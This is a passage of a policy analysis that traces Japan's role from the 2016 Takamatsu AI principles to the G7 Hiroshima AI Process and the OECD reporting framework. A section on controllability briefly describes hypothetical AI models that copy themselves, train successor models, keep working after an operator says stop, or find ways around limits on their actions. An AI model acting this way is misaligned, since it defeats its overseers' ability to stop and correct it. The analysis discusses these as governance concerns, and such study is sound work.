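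More than 50 organisations promised to use the new version, and MIC put the number at 57. They included OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI, the online retailer Zalando and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. By 2 October 2026 the OECD had published answers from only 31 organisations, Akinai reported. Seven were Japanese, the same number as in the first round, and Akinai concludes that the growth came entirely from abroad. The comparison is correct, but it leaves out that Japan had nine reporters in May, before the OECD started afresh with version 2.0.

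The framework began as a way to monitor developers of the most advanced AI, and with its wider membership it now also collects reports from companies that mostly use other people's models. Those reports are useful for learning how organisations manage AI in general, but a higher number of reports no longer necessarily means that more frontier developers are disclosing what they do.

### What self-reports can show

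The reports are voluntary and companies write them about themselves, so the obvious criticism is that they cannot show compliance with the Code. AI CERTs, a certification vendor, wrote in a blog post that critics point to self-reporting bias, and that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had found many answers to be high-level and lacking comparable measures. This account is second-hand and comes from a company with its own product to sell, but it fits the design of the first version, in which organisations mostly described their practices in their own words. AI CERTs also reported that all of the first 19 reports mentioned red-teaming. If so, a mention of red-teaming does not help readers tell careful developers from careless ones unless the reports also explain what the testers tried and found.

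The OECD's own assessment was more favourable. It analysed the early reports in 2025 and found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, according to a press release that EACCNY reposted as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. The OECD based this finding on what the organisations had written about themselves. Salesforce, which has filed reports under the framework, defends it in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, arguing that common reporting reduces the fragmentation of AI governance.

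Comparability is the better defence, and version 2.0 has improved it. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, written by three of its staff members, explains that readers can now see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The same staff members are preparing a fuller analysis, and organisations can submit reports for it until 15 January 2027.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of these describe specific ways of identifying the risks that agents create. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach and the other systems it connects to. This early result shows how the new format helps, because the gap would have been hard to find in 31 free-form essays. The figures are based on what organisations say about themselves,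 so they cannot establish whether the 20 follow the procedures they describe, or whether those procedures catch dangerous behaviour before release.

The reports are therefore most useful as a starting point for others, such as regulators or customers, who could ask a company to prove a practice it has claimed in public or explain why it lacks one that most of its competitors report. Without such follow-up, the Reporting Framework is only a fairly detailed record of promises and descriptions. The European Union already has binding rules, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents version 2.0 as a complement to them.

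### The G7 turns to frontier AI security

In 2026, under the French presidency, the G7 began to focus on the security of the most capable models. Japan had prepared for this with France. When President Emmanuel Macron visited Japan in April, the two countries issued a joint statement on AI that covered safety and security, and agreed to set up a high-level dialogue, according to *AI Diplomacy* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

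The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and made secure AI the first of their four priorities. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they recognised that AI systems could have design flaws or security vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors could misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They called for a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks and did not mention loss of control.

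They praised the Hiroshima AI Process's revised Reporting Framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to risk assessment more coherent, and welcomed the expansion of the Friends Group and its Action Plan. They also planned new discussions on making risk assessments comparable. Organisations use the framework to report how they assess risks, but there was apparently still no agreed way for governments to compare the results.

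At the Evian summit in June 2026, the G7's leaders promised to coordinate more closely on advanced AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Access had not been a theme of the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023.

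The digital ministers discussed the subject again online on 20 October, and France published a chair's statement, which gives the host's account of a discussion and commits the other members to less than a joint declaration would. According to Akinai's summary, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation, the statement covers "frontier AI models" and two kinds of danger. One comes from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The other is misuse for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

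The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release, to identify, evaluate and reduce these risks. These measures were close to the first action in the 2023 Code. Cooperation between the governments was newer. According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding risks and incidents and sharing information about them.

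One option was a dedicated high-level group. Four G7 groups already deal with AI security: a digital working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of financial supervisors and a cyber group under the foreign ministries. A new group could connect them when a serious development in frontier AI affected more than one of them. The ministers did not decide to create it. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027, so the choice may soon depend largely on Washington.

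The Hiroshima AI Process had a secure but limited place in these plans. According to the statement, the discussion built on the process and on the May declaration. The Reporting Framework was one of several existing resources that the G7 could use, along with an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, standards bodies and an OECD working party. Akinai sees this as a gain for Japan, which can bring a framework it already has instead of competing over the design of a new institution. That is a fair view of Japan's diplomatic standing, but a questionnaire that companies answer once a year, and that nobody verifies, is poorly suited to warning governments quickly about a dangerous model. The G7 would need other channels for such warnings, even if it kept the Hiroshima name.

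Hisayuki Fujii, the MIC minister, told the meeting that the process served as a common foundation for international AI governance and had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered Japan's help with risk assessment and information sharing, and proposed using the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. The group's members outside the G7 did not take part in this discussion. India, Kenya and South Korea, which belong to the group, were guests at the meeting but joined only for the item on protecting young people online.

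On 9 November, Sanae Takaichi, who had chaired the Takamatsu meeting in 2016 and was now prime minister, spoke online to a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. She named the same two dangers, the use of cutting-edge AI in cyberattacks and loss of control, as new security challenges. She said that international cooperation is essential because their effects cross borders, and that countries should discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with the risks. She also said that Japan aimed to host an AI summit soon, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026).

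The summit would belong to a series, separate from the G7's meetings, that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. Japan has taken part in these summits but has not yet hosted one. In Jiji's short account, Takaichi linked the plan to Japan's policy of a "free and open Indo-Pacific" and did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process.

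## How far the Hiroshima AI Process continues the Takamatsu proposal

Takaichi has made the most direct connection between Japan's two G7 initiatives. In her message of 15 March 2026 to the Friends Group, which a vice-minister read out in Tokyo, she recalled that in 2016, when she was MIC minister, Japan had called for an international discussion of AI's effects and of principles for developing it. She added that Japan had "compiled" AI development principles. She said Japan stayed active in international discussions in the same spirit, and when it next held the G7 presidency, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process and drew up the first international norms for generative AI.

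### Who linked the two, and when

Academics connected Japan's 2016 and 2023 G7 presidencies before the Hiroshima summit. The University of Tokyo's *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination*, a set of recommendations for the summit, credits Japan's 2016 draft with having "catalyzed international attention on the need for AI governance". The university expected the 2023 summit to be similarly important. It proposed joint action on international standards, research on how people and AI work together, education, and forums for discussion, but did not ask for a code of conduct for developers. In *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, Ken Sakamura, who founded a faculty of information networking at Toyo University, wrote that the 2016 talks led to the OECD and G20 principles, but that the situation had since "changed significantly".

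Officials said less about the link to Takamatsu in 2023. At Takasaki, the G7 ministers mentioned 2016 only briefly, without naming Takamatsu. The Code of Conduct names the OECD's principles as its foundation and mentions neither 2016 nor Takamatsu. When the G7 leaders welcomed the Code in October, they traced it to the ministers' work on the Hiroshima AI Process that year (G7, 2023).

Takaichi herself had two good opportunities to draw the link in 2023, when she was minister for science and technology policy. She and Takeaki Matsumoto, then MIC minister, contributed remarks to the government's new AI Strategy Council in May and June. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) and *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), she discussed Japan's research capacity, leaks of sensitive technology, guidelines for companies and disinformation. Neither minister mentioned Takamatsu. Their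 remarks were short and about current policy, so this is weak evidence that they saw no connection, but it does suggest the connection was not yet a standard part of the government's account.

MIC's 2023 publications support the same conclusion. Its annual white paper, *令和5年版 情報通信白書*, traces continuous G7 and G20 talks back to Takamatsu, but these talks were on the digital economy in general. MIC's history of the Hiroshima AI Process, published that December, begins with the May summit.

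Histories that begin with Takamatsu became common afterwards. An early example is *AIに関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成AIのインパクト* (October 2023) by 上河辺, a researcher at JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that promotes the digital economy. It begins its account of Japan's AI rules with the Takamatsu proposal, but treats the proposal as part of the history of domestic guidelines and covers the Hiroshima AI Process in a separate chapter. MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) put both events on one timeline in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), an overview of their April 2024 guidelines for business. In June 2024 Yoichi Iida, who had chaired the G7's working group on the process, opened his "History of Discussions on AI principles" with Takamatsu (in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*).

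So officials traced the Hiroshima AI Process directly to the Takamatsu proposal mainly after the Process had produced its texts. They may still be right, but timelines like these show only the order of events, not that one led to another.

### What "compiled" can mean

The Japanese verb in Takaichi's message, *torimatomeru*, means to put something together in finished form. It can describe a ministry putting together its own draft or the chair of a meeting putting together a text that several governments have agreed. MIC and METI used it both ways on one page of their overview, for their own draft guidelines and for the policy framework that the G7 adopted in December 2023.

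Takaichi's statement is roughly right if she meant Japan's own draft, although MIC's expert panel had finished the principles two weeks before the ministers met. It is wrong if she meant that the G7 agreed on the principles, because the ministers adopted none of the eight, and only Japan, Germany and Italy signed up to discuss "possible principles".

In its own record of May 2016, MIC used the same verb for the basic principles and action plans in the charter and the joint declaration, which the ministers had adopted. But on AI, it recorded only support for starting a discussion. At the closing press conference, Takaichi also spoke of the AI principles as work still to be done.

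Takaichi's sentence fits these records only if it refers to Japan's own draft. The grammar allows that reading because Japan is the implied subject. But she said the compiling took place at the G7 meeting itself, and in the next sentence she credited Japan in the same way with drawing up the 2023 norms, which the whole G7 had adopted. A listener from a government outside the G7 could easily have concluded that the G7 agreed on AI principles in 2016.

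### The ministry, the form and the OECD

Her broader claim of continuity does not depend on that verb. MIC is the most obvious link. It presented the principles in 2016 and, according to 上河辺, joined METI and Japan's Digital Agency in setting up the G7 working group for the Hiroshima AI Process on 30 May 2023. MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society wrote the draft guidelines of 2017 and later helped prepare the guidelines for business.

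Tagui Ichikawa, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, found that METI took over from MIC as the lead on AI governance within Japan once the OECD had adopted its principles and attention moved from writing principles to applying them (Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*).

There was less continuity in personnel. Takaichi no longer headed MIC in 2023. Iida's slides of June 2024 list him as an assistant vice-minister at MIC and chair of both the OECD's digital policy committee and the G7 working group. These overlapping roles help explain how closely the three bodies worked together on the Hiroshima texts, but they are not evidence of a link to Takamatsu.

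The material Japan gave the other governments to work with matters more. Matsumoto told the AI Strategy Council in June 2023 that Japan had presented a summary of the council's May paper on AI issues at the working group's first meeting, as a foundation for the G7's discussions (Cabinet Office). Ichikawa describes the paper as mainly about the risks of generative AI and therefore different from Japan's earlier AI strategies. Matsumoto did not mention giving the working group the eight principles or the 2017 draft.

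Both initiatives were non-binding. Tsuchiya (2018), the MIC official who later summarised the Takamatsu meeting, described Takaichi's proposal as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework", and the Code of Conduct is "voluntary guidance". This is weak evidence of continuity, because almost everything the G7 agrees is non-binding, but it was also what Japan wanted. Ichikawa finds that Japan has consistently preferred voluntary guidelines at home, partly because its legal system makes it difficult to regulate a technology in advance. The main difference is in follow-up. Japan's 2016 page did not provide for checking what developers did, while the G7 promised in the Code to develop monitoring tools.

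The OECD is the strongest link between the Takamatsu proposal and the Hiroshima AI Process, because it is the only one that connects their texts. In 2016, MIC used the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as its model. Japan's proposal contributed to discussions that preceded the OECD AI Principles, and the G7 then based the Code on those principles. If the Takamatsu proposal influenced the OECD's text, it also indirectly influenced the Code.

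How much the 2016 Takamatsu discussion influenced later work is open to dispute. The G7 ministers at Takasaki made the modest claim that it "helped pave the way". Ichikawa goes further and describes Japan as actively involved in formulating the OECD AI Principles "since 2016", although the OECD only decided to form its expert group in 2018.

Other governments also played a large part. According to Iida's own history, Italy's 2017 presidency contributed a vision of "human-centric AI" and Canada's 2018 presidency contributed a "common vision for the future of AI", both before the OECD finished its work. The University of Tokyo also credits international organisations, companies, industry associations and civil society groups with developing AI principles after 2016.

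Japan's list and the OECD's both include transparency, security, safety and accountability, but these ideas are so general that two groups could easily have arrived at them separately. None of these accounts identifies a passage in the OECD's text that came from Japan's draft. There is good evidence that Japan helped start the discussion, but little evidence that it determined the result.

### What survived from the eight principles

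The table compares the principles that MIC circulated in 2016 with the 2023 Code. The numbers in brackets refer to the Code's actions.

| Outcome | Takamatsu, 2016 | Code of Conduct, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | Transparency: people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Developers publish reports on capabilities, limits and tests (3); explainability is a research goal (1) |
| Persists | Security: the system is robust and dependable | Developers fix vulnerabilities (2) and protect model weights and servers (6) |
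| Persists | Safety: the system does not endanger lives or bodies | Developers test for a wide range of risks, including harm to a whole city (1) |
| Persists | Privacy: the system does not infringe privacy | Developers protect personal data (11) and disclose privacy policies (5) |
| Persists | Accountability: developers answer to users and others | Developers publish reports (3) and set out who manages risks (5) |
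| Persists in part | Ethics: developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Human rights, fairness and democracy appear in the introduction, but there is no separate action |
| Disappears | User assistance: the system helps users and offers them choices | No equivalent; users get information (3) and labels (7) |
| Disappears | Controllability: humans can control the system | No equivalent; self-replication is on the list of risks (1) |
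| New | – | Sharing information about incidents (4) |
| New | – | Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content (7) |
| New | – | Research on risks (8), work on global challenges (9) and technical standards (10) |
| New | – | Safeguards for intellectual property (11) |
| New | – | Weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation as named risks (1) |

Six of the eight principles are still recognisable, but some have changed considerably in meaning. In 2016 transparency meant that people should be able to explain a system's behaviour, whereas in the Code it mostly means publishing information about the system. A developer could therefore be transparent in the Code's sense by publishing an excellent report about a model whose behaviour nobody can explain.

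The Hiroshima Process also focuses less on networks than the Takamatsu proposal did. The Code mentions the effects of "system interaction" and the risk that one event could set off a chain reaction, but the G7 wrote it for developers of the most advanced models, whether or not those models connect to other AIs.

Most of the additions reflect what governments feared from generative AI. Japan sent the other members a questionnaire in June 2023. According to 上河辺, every member that replied named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named breaches of intellectual property rights and threats to privacy. Of these concerns, only privacy was on the list in 2016.

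Japan's guidelines for business keep the two sets of rules apart. MIC and METI drew on MIC's 2017 and 2019 guidelines for the guidance on all AI systems, and put the Hiroshima texts in a separate part for businesses that deal with advanced systems. The ministries thus treated the Hiroshima rules as an addition to the older work, which remained in use. This is probably the most accurate official account of how the two are related.

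### Controllability from 2016 to 2026

The Hiroshima AI Process continues the Takamatsu proposal unevenly, and human control is the best example. MIC's third principle in 2016 was "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The Nation reported before the meeting that some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045, and that a growing number of people wanted ways to stop AI programs from running out of control and harming people. The principle covered every AI network system and every way of losing control, whether through a fault, an attack or the system's own behaviour.

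The Code has no such principle. In it, the word "control" refers to security measures and to an AI system's capacity to control physical equipment, but never to human control over AI. The nearest counterpart is the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models, one of seven risks that developers should consider in testing.

People usually stop a program by shutting down the computer it runs on. That is not enough if a model has already copied itself to another computer. If it has trained a second model, that model could continue the same unwanted behavior.

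A company that tests its model and finds that it can do neither of these things has dealt with this item in the Code. But the model might still carry on with a task after its operator tells it to stop, or find a way around limits on what it may do. The 2016 principle would have applied to both cases. The company could examine them under the Code's general call to identify risks, but the G7 did not list them.

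The Code has one advantage here, because self-replication is specific enough to test for, whereas MIC's page contained no indication of how to establish that a system was controllable.

By October 2026 the G7's digital ministers were explicitly discussing loss of control. The concern had been prominent in 2016, was reduced to a single item in 2023, and was one of the main subjects by 2026. MIC's panel had expected loss of control only in the last of its four stages, whereas the ministers discussed what developers could do about it before releasing their next models.

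In substance, this is partly a return to Takamatsu, but the ministers were building on the Hiroshima AI Process, as Akinai reported. The models' growing abilities probably explain the return better than any memory of the 2016 list.

### ChatGPT and Japan's own AI strategy

The simplest argument against continuity is that ChatGPT caused the Hiroshima AI Process. Even MIC officials have described its origin this way. In July 2025 Teramura and Iida presented a slide about the process, headed "How it started", that began with the release of ChatGPT, followed by GPT-4 in March 2023 and the meeting at Takasaki, although their general timeline of AI governance began with Takamatsu. A participant told Asia News Network that the discussions at Takasaki were "very intense", and the outlet reported that talk of ChatGPT dominated the meeting.

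MIC also presented generative AI as a break with earlier rules. In undated slides for a cloud-computing conference, MIC listed problems that "current principles" could not fully handle, such as leaks of confidential information, disinformation and copyright infringement, and gave these as the reason for considering new rules. On this account, the Hiroshima AI Process was necessary partly because the older principles were not enough.

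ChatGPT explains the timing of the Hiroshima AI Process and most of its new content, but it explains the form of the G7's response less well. The G7 could build on agreed OECD principles within months because governments, including Japan's, had been discussing them since 2016. Without ChatGPT, the G7 would probably still have discussed AI in 2023, since the ministers' action plan on interoperability was not specific to generative AI. It seems much less likely that the G7 would have written a code for developers of the most advanced systems that year.

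Ichikawa's research raises a different doubt, about how committed Japan was to AI governance between its two presidencies. Ichikawa counted the sentences about governance in four governments' AI strategies and related publications:

| Publication | Share of sentences about governance |
|---|---|
| European Union, white paper on AI (2020) | 65% |
| United States, AI.gov website (December 2022) | 26% |
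| United Kingdom, national AI strategy (2021) | 24% |
| Japan, AI Strategy 2022 | 2.5% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the EU's white paper was largely about possible regulation, the American entry is a website, and Japan's strategy was mainly about getting AI into use. Japan had also published separate guidelines on governance, as Ichikawa acknowledges, and the study attributes the low figure to a lack of public interest rather than to ignorance of the international debate. Still, the gap is very large, and Japan's government helped to fund the study, so hostility to Tokyo is unlikely to explain the result. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI governance has been a steady national priority since 2016.

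Ichikawa also noticed that the chapters on AI risk in Japan's strategies begin with its "international contribution". The study concludes that Japan cared more about making countries' rules compatible than about reducing risks at home. Japan could not set standards through its companies' market power, as the United States could, or promote its own rules worldwide, as the EU could, so it sought international agreement on core principles. That would explain why Japan used both presidencies to propose rules for AI developers even though governance took up little of its own strategy in between. It also suggests that the continuity between the two proposals comes more from Japan's diplomacy than from a settled view of what developers should do.
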